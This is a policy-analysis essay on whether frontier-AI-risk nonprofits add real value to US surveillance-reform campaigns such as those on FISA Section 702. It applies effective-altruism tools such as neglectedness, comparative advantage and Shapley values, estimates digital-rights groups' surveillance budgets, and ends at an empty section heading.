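# What Frontier-Risk Groups Add to Surveillance Campaigns Led by Digital-Rights Organizations

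## The organizations, the laws and the campaigns

Government surveillance is the collection and searching of information about people by police, immigration and intelligence agencies. In the United States, nonprofits have spent decades trying to limit it through lawsuits, lobbying and public pressure. Most of this effort has come from digital-rights organizations, meaning groups whose established work includes privacy and civil liberties in technology. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) are the best known.

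A newer kind of nonprofit has begun to join them. Frontier-risk groups exist mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from the most advanced ("frontier") AI, such as engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control. In March 2026 three such groups, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, signed a letter to Congress on surveillance law. Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026) lists all the signers, which range from the ACLU to a chapter of Catholic sisters. The frontier-risk groups could bring expertise, money or supporters that the campaigns lack, or they could just be adding their names to work that others were already doing.

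### Two sets of organizations

The ACLU does the widest range of surveillance work among the established groups. Its *Harris on Surveillance*, a 2024 plan for a possible Harris presidency, covers federal lawsuits, suits for government records, lobbying in Congress and campaigns for state and city laws. EFF has lawyers, technologists and activists on staff. It supports bans on government use of face recognition and investigates the surveillance technology that agencies use at the US-Mexico border.

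The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) are policy groups based in Washington. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, publishes detailed legal analysis of surveillance statutes. Demand Progress lobbies and builds coalitions, and it organized the March letter with the Project On Government Oversight. Amnesty Tech is the technology arm of Amnesty International. Much of its best-known work concerns countries outside the United States, where its Security Lab examines the phones of journalists and activists for traces of spyware.

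FLI is the oldest of the three frontier-risk groups. It is best known for its March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and drew more than 30,000 signatures. It also gives grants, including to Encode.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth organization when she was 15. Qureshi describes how it grew to lead an unlikely coalition that includes conservative family groups, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. It specializes in legislation on the companies that build frontier AI. Encode's list of its wins includes California's SB 53, which requires those companies to disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report risks, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. None of the listed wins concerns government surveillance. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, came from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, according to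 the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*.

The Alliance for Secure AI, launched in June 2025, is the youngest of the groups. *Shifting the Narrative*, a rather promotional profile in International Business Times, describes it as an effort to educate the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI. It does this through advertising, op-eds and meetings with lawmakers.

The two sets of organizations overlap more than these descriptions suggest. When Encode was still called Encode Justice, three of its local chapters joined the Electronic Frontier Alliance, EFF's network of grassroots groups. In an interview with EFF, the leader of the North Carolina chapter described lobbying the city council of Cary to pass a police surveillance bill based on an ACLU model. So Encode's members were working on surveillance before the 2026 fights, and in Cary they supplied labor for a policy that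 a digital-rights organization had already developed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is harder to classify because its agenda is broader than a frontier-risk group's, but some of its money comes from funders concerned with frontier risk. Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI describes its scope as current harms, national security concerns and emerging risks. Its recommendations in *Our Priorities* range from deceptive election content to tests of whether AI systems can help people make biological weapons. *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists a $3 million grant to ARI from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, under the foundation's program on potential risks from advanced AI.

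ARI's allies on surveillance don't settle how to label it either. ARI did not sign the March letter, but in mid-2026 it signed another with the Brennan Center, CDT, Demand Progress and EPIC. Rocco's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* does not name FLI, Encode or the Alliance among that letter's signers. Counting ARI among the newcomers would give them a fuller record on surveillance than FLI, Encode and the Alliance have by themselves, so it is safer to credit ARI's work to ARI alone.

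AI companies are not frontier-risk groups, even when they take the same position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* points out that Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a court order. The company fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 partly over that kind of data. Unlike an advocacy group, Anthropic sells AI, so it can refuse a contract and has customers and investors to consider. Encode and ARI both decline corporate money.

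### What the campaigns are trying to change

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the calls, emails and texts of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies choose the targets and direct companies such as Google and AT&T to turn over the messages. The FISA Court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. The agencies need not suspect a target of wrongdoing. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026) gives the example of a journalist in London who has sources in the British government. An agency that targets the journalist also collects the messages that American friends, relatives and colleagues send to the journalist.

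Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continues. In March, the FISA Court approved a new one-year certification, which remains valid until it expires even though the statute has lapsed. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it was still unsettled on November 18 whether Congress would restore the authority through the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that supporters of renewal were pressing for that route even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program.

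In a backdoor search, an FBI agent searches data already collected under Section 702 for an American's name or email address and reads the results without a warrant. The government calls this a "U.S. person query". The FBI ran more than 57,000 of them in 2023, according to a Brennan Center (2026) fact sheet, and in recent years agents have searched for 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

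Judges disagree about whether backdoor searches are lawful. The FISA Court has upheld them. In December 2024 a federal district judge held in United States v. Hasbajrami that they ordinarily require a warrant, and the Supreme Court has not taken up the question. The main reform proposal would require a court order before an agency reads the content of an American's messages, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and tracing the targets of a cyberattack. An agency could still check without an order whether the database held anything on the person. Opponents cite national security. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for the proposal, answers that the government has given very few examples of a backdoor search proving useful.

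The government can buy personal data that it would need a court order to demand. This data broker loophole has a different legal source from Section 702, so a warrant rule for Section 702 would leave it open. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone and email providers from handing certain records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop them from giving those records to private buyers. It also does not cover many of the apps that now collect people's locations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn't Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* traces one such sale. Muslim prayer apps and dating apps sold location data in bulk to a broker called Babel Street, which used it to build a tracking tool. US Special Operations Command bought access to the tool in 2020.

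The Supreme Court ruled in 2018, in Carpenter v. United States, that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where a phone has been. The Defense Intelligence Agency does not read that ruling as covering data it buys. AI makes these purchases more dangerous because bulk data is of little use until someone sorts it. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* centers on the danger of the government combining huge data purchases with advanced AI.

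Government agencies identify people with face recognition software, which compares a photograph with the faces in a database and returns likely matches. Immigration agents do this with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which searches several government databases at once. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents using the app on people they encountered in Minnesota during a large enforcement campaign in 2026. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also plans to give other agencies, potentially more than a thousand, a face recognition app that checks immigration status. Campaigns against government face recognition often seek an outright ban rather than a warrant rule.

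### Why frontier-risk groups care about surveillance

Groups that worry about pandemics and runaway AI also have a reason to worry about surveillance, which is AI-enabled power concentration, where a small group uses advanced AI to gain extreme, unchecked power. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Our Position on AI* (2024) lists "extreme power concentration" second among its concerns, after extreme risk, and gives "governments using AI for Orwellian surveillance and control" as its first example. FLI argues that once AI has given one group enough power across enough areas of life, that group could lock in its control and the change could quickly become irreversible.

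FLI mostly asserts that surveillance can lead to lock-in rather than arguing for it, but the missing steps are easy to supply. People who want to remove a government have to find each other and organize, and a government that can read everyone's messages and follow everyone's movements can stop them early. In the past, this surveillance took many informers and clerks, any of whom might refuse or leak. With AI, it takes far fewer people. On this view, a warrant rule matters more for preserving people's ability to remove a future government than for protecting any one person's privacy.

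That motive differs from the ACLU's, which starts from people whom agencies have already harmed, such as protesters, Muslims on watchlists and immigrants. Both motives lead to the same position on Section 702, but they need not always do so. Someone worried about lock-in might put most of their effort into federal intelligence powers and very little into a city's license plate readers.

There are also two reasons not to give FLI's statement too much weight. First, it lists five examples of FLI's own work against power concentration, including lobbying on the EU's AI Act and a grants program of up to $5 million, but none is a surveillance campaign. Second, the newcomers don't always use the lock-in argument. *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans* (2026), a RealClearWire op-ed by the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, discusses ICE, the data company Palantir,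 license plate cameras and personal liberty, but not lock-in. An ACLU lobbyist could also have made most of its arguments.

### The work in a campaign

Joining a campaign can mean anything from signing a letter to spending ten years on a lawsuit. Campaign work can be divided into eight tasks: litigation, records requests, forensic investigation, technical research, lobbying, local organizing, publicity and fundraising.

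Litigation is slow, and secrecy makes it slower, because a plaintiff has to show that the government spied on them in particular. When the ACLU sued on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation and eight other organizations over the National Security Agency's searches of internet traffic, the government used its state secrets privilege to block review. ACLU lawyers therefore search criminal cases, press releases and testimony for signs of secret surveillance, and help defense attorneys challenge it. The ACLU took part in Hasbajrami, in which the ruling on backdoor searches came after more than a decade (EFF, 2025). An amicus brief, a legal argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case, costs much less. Encode has filed one, though in the dispute over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

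Records requests force agencies to release documents, and they often end in court too. In July 2024, for example, the ACLU sued the Justice and Homeland Security departments for files on the hubs where federal and state police share intelligence. Forensic investigation establishes that a particular device or person was a target, as Amnesty's Security Lab does with infected phones. Technical research examines what the tools can do more generally, such as how reliably an AI system can identify the person behind an anonymous account. One would most expect AI specialists to contribute something new to this last task.

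Lobbying includes drafting bills, meeting congressional staff, writing joint letters and testifying. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) presented EFF's views on AI to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Encode's record in state capitals shows that it can lobby well, at least on other subjects. The students' work in Cary is an example of local organizing. Publicity includes op-eds, advertisements and polls. Fundraising pays for all the other work. A newcomer that gives money to an experienced litigator may do more for a lawsuit than one that hires its own lawyers.

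For each of these tasks, the newcomers' contribution is whatever would be missing if they stayed out. An amicus brief with an argument that no other filing contained would count, and so would a meeting that a senator's office took only because Encode asked for it. Signatures are weaker evidence. Without FLI, Encode and the Alliance, the March letter would still have gone to Congress with 130 names on it. EFF, which has its own lobbying sheet on Section 702, did not sign it, so the list of signers is a poor guide to who does the work.

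## Theory: how to judge what one more group adds

A group can join a good campaign and add almost nothing, either because others would have done the same work or because its staff would have achieved more elsewhere. The best-known method for estimating what extra effort adds comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many donors to frontier-risk groups belong to it, so its reasoning probably also influences which campaigns those groups join.

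### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky devised the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013, at the organization that became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned its three factors into ratios. EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the definitions:

- importance = good done ÷ percent of the problem solved
- tractability = percent of the problem solved ÷ percent increase in resources
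- neglectedness = percent increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "percent of the problem solved" between the first and second, and "percent increase in resources" between the second and third. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 50 units of good and requires 10% more resources. If $1 million would increase the field's resources by 4%, it would do 50 × 0.1 × 4 = 20 units of good. In a smaller field, where $1 million would increase resources by 25%, it would do 125 units.

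That last step assumes that a 1% increase in resources does as much good in a small field as in a large one. The usual justification is diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a field's resources adds the same amount of value. Let R be the field's annual spending and V the value it produces. Then

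V = k ln R, and the marginal value is dV/dR = k/R.

The constant k combines importance and tractability. If two fields have the same k, an extra dollar does more good in the smaller one (the neglectedness rule).

Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between a field that spends $25 million a year and one that spends $4 million. The gift adds k ln(26/25), or 0.039k, in the larger field and k ln(5/4), or 0.223k, in the smaller one, which is 5.7 times as much. This ratio assumes k is the same in both fields. If k is six times as large in the $25 million field, the gift does slightly more good there. Such a difference is quite possible when one field has a drafted bill with many supporters in Congress and groups in the other are still looking for remedies.

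The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, ranks problems with this framework. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, it scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference. The gap between $25 million and $4 million is about 1.6 points. 80,000 Hours considers a total gap of three points or less a close call and is reasonably confident only at four points, a hundredfold difference. By this standard, a field that is six times smaller can't be confidently ranked higher on neglectedness alone.

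### Why returns might be logarithmic

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns and names lobbying for a range of related policy changes as a possible case. He assumes that a field contains many separate problems, that they vary enormously in difficulty, and that the harder ones are not systematically more valuable.

For example, imagine ten reforms that cost $100,000 each, ten that cost $1 million each and ten that cost $10 million each, all equally good. Campaigners who start with the cheapest win ten reforms for their first $1 million. The next ten cost another $10 million, and the last ten another $100 million. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending buys the same additional benefit.

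In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one success is far more valuable than the next, and he warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. The exclusion may cover surveillance reform, since a warrant rule for backdoor searches may be worth more than every smaller change to Section 702 combined. The warning applies to work on AI-enabled power concentration, which has barely begun. The formula is therefore a rough guide at best in either field. The paper's data also come from areas such as drug approvals and the history of research, where there is usually no opponent trying to reverse each success.

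Returns may also diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. A more general formula makes marginal value proportional to 1/R^η, with η = 1 as the logarithmic case. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default but used η = 0.375 for GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities. With the same k, an extra dollar does about six times as much good in the $4 million field as in the $25 million field if η = 1, but only about twice as much if η = 0.375.

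### When the neglectedness rule breaks

Legislation has thresholds. If all 435 members of the House vote, a bill passes with 218 votes and fails with any fewer. *Against neglectedness* argues more generally that the framework does not suit causes in which little good happens until the work is complete. Lobbyists rarely know exactly how many votes they have, so each extra dollar has some chance of deciding the outcome. That chance is highest when the vote is close, as it was in 2024 when the House tied on a warrant requirement. Close votes also attract money, so a crowded campaign near its threshold can be a better use of money than a neglected one far from it.

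The neglectedness ratio leaves out opponents, who also affect how much extra money achieves. Suppose that a campaign's chance of winning equals its share of total spending by both sides. If campaigners and opponents each have $25 million, another $1 million raises the campaigners' chance from 50% to 51%. If the campaigners have $4 million and the opponents have $200 million, another $1 million raises it by only about half a percentage point. The second campaign is more neglected, but the extra money achieves about half as much. Opposition in surveillance policy is also hard to measure in dollars, since intelligence officials can brief Congress as part of their jobs.

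In some fields, returns rise before they fall. Donny Feng argues that most real fields follow an S-shaped curve, in which early money achieves little because of upfront costs and inexperience. Feng's examples of large upfront investments include passing legislation. *A cause can be too neglected* concludes that the size of a contribution matters, because set-up costs may use up a small one. In surveillance litigation, for example, one year's pay for one lawyer would not have been enough to start a case like Hasbajrami, but it could have helped lawyers who were already in court. Feng's detailed cases are solar power and meat substitutes, which get cheaper with investment in larger-scale production. A warrant rule does not, so the argument applies better to building an organization than to winning any particular vote.

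Because the neglectedness rule has so many exceptions, some people would rather drop it. *tlevin's Quick takes* argued in March 2025 that neglectedness is only a clue to tractability, and that it is often easier to look directly at what more money or staff would achieve. US politics is crowded, for instance, yet newcomers from effective altruism found valuable work there on polling and message testing. Karthik Tadepalli replied that this work was valuable because nobody else was going to do it. If dozens of think tanks had planned the same polls, paying for them would have changed nothing.

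A third participant, David Moss, argued that broad rules are most useful when someone is comparing whole fields and can't yet see the individual projects. This seems right, and it makes the neglectedness rule less useful for judging surveillance campaigns, because the newcomers' letters, op-eds and legal filings are specific enough to examine one at a time.

### Is surveillance policy neglected?

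Tadepalli also wrote that "Every neglected field is a subset of a non-neglected field." Anyone can therefore make a cause look neglected by defining it more narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns about this in its framework, and its claim about power concentration is a good test of the warning.

In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says that many people in governments, the legal system, academia and civil society work on concentrated power in general, but that it knows of only "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on the AI-enabled form. By comparison, its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means trying to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them in check. Funding is also small. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant program on AI-enabled power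 concentration, worth $4 million. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million for a research agenda that includes preventing AI-enabled coups.

The count of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration is plausible, but it does not show that ordinary surveillance policy is neglected. If a warrant rule for backdoor searches would help prevent such concentration, as the lock-in argument implies, then an ACLU lawyer who has spent years on that rule has been working on the problem too, whatever her reasons, and the true count is well above a few dozen. If the rule has nothing to do with the problem, the count doesn't measure how many people work on the rule.

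The next dollar spent on Section 702 does no more good if a defender of the claim reclassifies the ACLU's work as indirect effort, on the grounds that the ACLU is not trying to prevent an AI-enabled takeover. 80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of its neglectedness scores, so the reclassification would raise that score. But 80,000 Hours corrects for this with a lower tractability score, because doubling the direct effort solves less of a problem when other people have already tried the promising approaches.

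80,000 Hours does not list surveillance law among its remedies either. Its suggestions include auditing AI models for secret loyalties, writing careful contracts between AI companies and governments, and protecting whistleblowers. The list is only illustrative, so the omission is weak evidence. Still, Encode's existing work on disclosure and employee protections is closer to those remedies than a Section 702 campaign would be.

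Treating surveillance as a priority has some older support. In 2022, 80,000 Hours rated it a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. The rating means that surveillance might prove to be a top global problem if someone studied it more closely, but it doesn't measure how many people are trying to reform American surveillance law. The entry's reading list also includes work on how to make lawful surveillance protect privacy, which is a rather different project from ending backdoor searches.

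A narrower task within surveillance policy could still be neglected. Perhaps very few people are testing how well current AI agents can profile someone using data bought from brokers. But a calculation of what another group would add by doing this testing has to use the importance and neglectedness of the same task. It would be a mistake to multiply the importance of preventing permanent tyranny by the neglectedness of testing one kind of tool.

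Counts like these can also go out of date quickly. TNW, a technology news site, reported a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together give about $37 billion a year. If one-thousandth of that went to work on AI-enabled power concentration, that work would receive $37 million a year, more than nine times the $4 million program.

### Comparative advantage

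Even if surveillance work is valuable, a frontier-risk group may not be the right one to do it. David Ricardo's 1817 example about trade shows why. In his figures, Portugal needed 80 workers for a year to make a quantity of wine and 90 to make a quantity of cloth. England needed 120 for the same wine and 100 for the same cloth. Portugal was better at both, yet both countries gained if Portugal made wine and England made cloth and they traded, because England gave up less wine to make cloth than Portugal did.

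Nonprofits can make the same calculation with staff time. Suppose that group A is an established digital-rights organization and group B is a newcomer, with these invented outputs:

| | Surveillance work per staff-year | Frontier-risk work per staff-year | Surveillance work lost per unit of frontier-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 units | 5 units | 2 units |
| Group B | 4 units | 4 units | 1 unit |

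Group A is better than group B at both surveillance and frontier-risk work. Suppose the two groups want four units of frontier-risk work between them. B would need one staff-year to do it, in which it could have done four units of surveillance work. A would need only 0.8 of a staff-year, but could have done eight units of surveillance work in that time. So B should do the frontier-risk work and A should keep to surveillance.

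This division of labor is best when a unit of frontier-risk work is worth between one and two units of surveillance work. If it is worth more than two, both groups should do frontier-risk work. If it is worth less than one, both should do surveillance work. The reverse assignment, with A on frontier risk and B on surveillance, is never best.

However, the answer can change for a task narrower than "surveillance work." Suppose the campaign needs six tests of what AI models can do with personal data. B already employs people who evaluate models, so it can run all six in one staff-year, giving up four units of frontier-risk work. A would have to learn how, so it would need six staff-years and give up 60 units of surveillance work. If the tests are worth running at all, B should almost certainly run them. B may give up less than four units if the tests also help it understand dangerous capabilities.

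The real newcomers don't all resemble this version of group B. Encode and the Alliance mainly offer lobbying and publicity, which the established groups already do plenty of. FLI could fund model tests through its grants, but then it would be contributing money.

Ricardo's example also depends on exchange. Portugal can stop making cloth because England will sell it some. If Encode stays out of surveillance, nothing obliges the ACLU to hire another surveillance lobbyist or to leave frontier risk to Encode. 80,000 Hours recommends thinking about comparative advantage when people coordinate as a group, but it is unclear how much the ACLU and the newcomers coordinate. If they don't, B has to choose between four units of one kind of work and four of the other.

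### Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value

When several groups win something together, there are two common ways to measure what each one contributed. Counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the group. The Shapley value divides the credit for the joint result among the groups. Each group's share is the average value it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the groups could have joined.

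Sempere (2019) recommends the second measure in *Shapley values* and describes his enthusiasm for it as close to partisanship. Two cases show how the measures differ. In each, an established group and a newcomer campaign for a reform worth 100.

In one case, the reform is worth 100 and passes only if both groups work on it. If either had stayed out, the value would have been zero, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. The Shapley value averages what a group adds across the possible orders of joining. The first group to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each group is second in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

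In the other case, either group could have won the reform alone. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other. Each group's counterfactual impact is zero because the other would have won the reform anyway. The group that joins first adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 50.

| | Reform needs both groups | Either group would suffice |
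|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of counterfactual impacts | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 100 | 100 |

Counterfactual impacts can thus add up to twice the value of the reform or to nothing, while Shapley values always add up to the total. This is an advantage when comparing several groups' reports of their own success. But Shapley values have a serious defect for anyone who wants to know what the newcomers change. The newcomer's value is 50 in both cases, even though the reform would have failed without it in one and succeeded without it in the other.

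Sempere's best argument is that people who each try to maximize their counterfactual impact can end up with a worse total result. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can fund a joint project that needs both gifts and is worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 in the joint project and only 10 in a separate one, but the separate projects are worth 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the joint project and 10 each in the separate ones, which favors the better result.

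The reply is that the right choice depends on whether Bob has already decided. If Bob has irrevocably given to the joint project, Alice's gift completes it and the world gets 15. If she funds her own project instead, Bob's gift achieves nothing and the world gets 10. Alice would make that mistake if she chose the project with the higher Shapley value, which is 10 for her own project and 7.5 for the joint one. A defender of the Shapley value can answer that once Bob's choice is fixed, Alice is the only person still deciding. Sempere notes that the Shapley value and counterfactual impact are the same for a single agent, so this defense turns the Shapley value back into counterfactual impact.

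A similar dispute arises when either group could win the reform, worth 100, alone. If each expects the other to act and so sees its own counterfactual impact as zero, neither may campaign, and the reform is lost. If they went by their Shapley values, 50 each, both would campaign. But suppose the established group is certain to campaign and the newcomer could do other work worth 20. If the newcomer goes by its Shapley value, it compares 50 with 20 and joins the campaign, for a total of 100. If it goes by its counterfactual impact, it compares zero with 20 and does the other work, for a total of 120. Sempere offers an informal proof that people who maximize Shapley value per dollar also maximize the total, but this example seems to conflict with it. The two groups would do better to agree on who campaigns.

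Shapley values also depend on who counts as one member. Sempere imagines an organization that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state and raises the number of people vaccinated by 500,000. The organization gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one agent, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary. Similarly, if a reform needs the ACLU and all three newcomers, the same work by the newcomers earns them half the credit if they count as one bloc and three-quarters if they count separately.

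Under the Shapley value, the newcomers would get a large share of the credit for the March letter only if their signatures mattered more than the others. If only the number of signatures mattered, FLI, Encode and the Alliance would together get 3/133 of the credit, or about 2%. Counterfactual impact suits the question better because most of the established groups would presumably have kept campaigning without the newcomers. The Shapley value is more useful when groups are still planning a campaign together and each one's decision depends on the others.

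### Displacement of money and staff

If a newcomer replaces something that others would have supplied, its contribution is smaller than its budget. Sempere gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on bed nets. Without the charity, a government aid agency would have spent $500,000 on the nets. Instead, the agency spends that money on something half as useful. The charity's counterfactual impact is $1 million, minus the $500,000 that the agency no longer spends on nets, plus $250,000 for the good that the agency does elsewhere, which comes to $750,000.

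The same calculation applies when a newcomer funds a Section 702 campaign and an older funder withdraws its money. If the older funder moves that money to local campaigns against face recognition, most of the value of the newcomer's funding may survive. If the older funder stops funding work against surveillance altogether, that work gains much less than the newcomer spends.

A new gift can also attract more money. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity commits $1 million and a foundation adds $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The charity's impact is then $1.2 million. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that popular causes often work like this, and points to the abolition of slavery, for which Quakers allied with evangelical Christians. Feng thinks a new contributor is more likely to attract others to an obscure cause than to a well-funded one.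 The abolition example doesn't refute Feng, because it is one famous success and doesn't show how much any single ally added.

What a newcomer adds depends partly on what its staff would otherwise have done. If it hires a surveillance lawyer away from EFF, the campaign gains her work in the new job plus her replacement's work at EFF, minus what she would have done had she stayed. If the newcomer reassigns its own staff, frontier-risk work loses their time instead. Hiring someone who would otherwise be idle displaces the least work. Sempere considers a job worth 100 with several qualified, idle applicants. The counterfactual impact of any one applicant is zero, since another would have taken the job. With three applicants, the organization's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is about 8, so most of the credit goes to whoever created the position.

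Skilled people are harder to replace than money, as Feng points out, because they take time to train and can't easily switch subjects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI in the next several years, and only a tiny number of advisers who can vet the projects. The post is recruiting for those jobs, which is a reason to stress the shortage. If it is even roughly right, a frontier-risk group gives up much less by writing a check to the ACLU than by assigning its best researchers to surveillance. Yet those researchers may be the only resource the group has that the ACLU can't get elsewhere.

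Displacement is hard to observe directly. If an established funder cuts its surveillance grants soon after a newcomer arrives, the newcomer may have displaced it, but the funder may have been planning the cut anyway.

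## Financial records: who pays for surveillance work

American nonprofits publish a yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists their income, spending and number of employees, and many also publish audited accounts. These records show each organization's size fairly precisely, but they divide spending by type of activity, such as legal work or education, and hardly ever by cause. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much money goes to surveillance work.

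### The size of the organizations

The ACLU is by far the largest of the established groups. Its national organization spent $481.8 million in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). EFF (2026) reported spending $25.8 million in the year to June 2025. The Fight for the Future Education Fund, the charitable half of a group that campaigns on privacy and free speech online, spent $1.7 million in the same period. Among frontier-risk groups, the Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

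| Organization | Year | Revenue | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU (national) | to March 2025 | $554.6 million | $481.8 million | 695 |
| EFF | to June 2025 | $21.6 million | $25.8 million | 121 |
| Fight for the Future Education Fund | to June 2025 | $2.3 million | $1.7 million | shared with its sister organization |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2024 | $0.09 million | $17.4 million | 22 |

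The ACLU often reports a staff of 2,175, but 1,480 of them work for state affiliates, which keep their own accounts. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *2025 Financial Summary* (2026) shows $13.5 million in revenue for that affiliate alone. Adding the affiliates' budgets to the national budget would count some money twice, because the national organization spent $196.0 million supporting them.

Counts of supporters vary even more. The web page for the ACLU's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) claims 7 million activists and members, while the ACLU Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) mentions about 1.4 million supporters. The larger figure presumably includes people with much looser ties, such as those who once signed a petition.

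The ACLU is two legal entities. The ACLU Foundation litigates and educates the public, and gifts to it are tax-deductible. American Civil Liberties Union Inc lobbies, and gifts to it are not deductible. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows spending of $185.6 million, including $21.5 million for legislative advocacy and $88.3 million for the affiliates, the largest item. The total is therefore much more than the ACLU spends on lobbying Congress, and surveillance is only one of the subjects it lobbies on.

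EFF's revenue fell 26% in a year, from $29.4 million to $21.6 million. The drop is less serious than it looks, since about $5.3 million of the $7.8 million was in "other revenue", while gifts and grants fell by $2.6 million, or 12%. Two years earlier, EFF had taken in only $18.0 million, according to 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc*, a page that compiles its tax returns. EFF spent $4.2 million more than it received, but its net assets of $56.1 million would cover about two years of spending.

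### How much goes to surveillance

Most of the ACLU's money goes to causes other than surveillance. Its annual report has chapters on immigrants, LGBTQ people, voting, reproductive freedom and disability, but none on surveillance. Some of the immigration work probably involves surveillance, since immigration agents use face recognition and location data, but the accounts don't list that spending separately.

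The audited accounts of the ACLU Foundation (2024) do show, project by project, the dollar value of the free work that outside law firms did on ACLU cases. The total was $39.5 million in the year to March 2024. The Speech, Privacy and Technology Project received $1.34 million of it and the National Security Project $1.07 million. These two projects are the most likely to handle surveillance cases, and together they received 6.1% of the donated work, up from 5.2% the year before.

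These shares allow a rough estimate of the ACLU's surveillance spending:

1. The ACLU's programs cost $407.4 million in the year to March 2025. Of this, $42.7 million was donated legal work, which leaves $364.8 million in money.
2. Suppose that the two projects, and similar work in the affiliates, received the same share of this money as the projects did of the donated work. That would be 5.2% to 6.1%, or $19.0 million to $22.3 million.
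3. Both projects also do other work, such as free-speech cases. If surveillance takes up between a quarter and three-quarters of their effort, the ACLU spends between $4.7 million and $16.7 million a year on it.

That is between 1% and 3.5% of the national organization's spending. The third step is a guess and accounts for most of the range's width. The second step could also be wrong, because the ACLU's paid staff may divide their time quite differently from the volunteers. Law firms may prefer some causes to others, and their free work on voting cases rose from $8.9 million to $15.9 million in a single year, from 23% to 40% of the total. Without the voting project, the two projects' share in the year to March 2024 would be 10.3% rather than 6.1%.

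EFF reports one figure, $18.3 million, for all its programs. Surveillance must be a much larger part of its work than of the ACLU's, but EFF also works on free expression and copyright. If surveillance takes a quarter to half of program spending, EFF spends $4.6 million to $9.2 million a year on it. The same assumption gives $0.3 million to $0.6 million for the Fight for the Future Education Fund, whose programs cost $1.25 million.

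The three organizations together therefore spend very roughly $10 million to $27 million a year on surveillance work. The whole American field spends more, because EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Brennan Center, Demand Progress and ACLU affiliates using money they raise themselves also work on surveillance. The field is still small compared with the ACLU's total of $481.8 million. That total is about 30 to 100 times the ACLU's surveillance budget, so it doesn't show that surveillance reform has all the money it could use.

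### What the frontier-risk side spends

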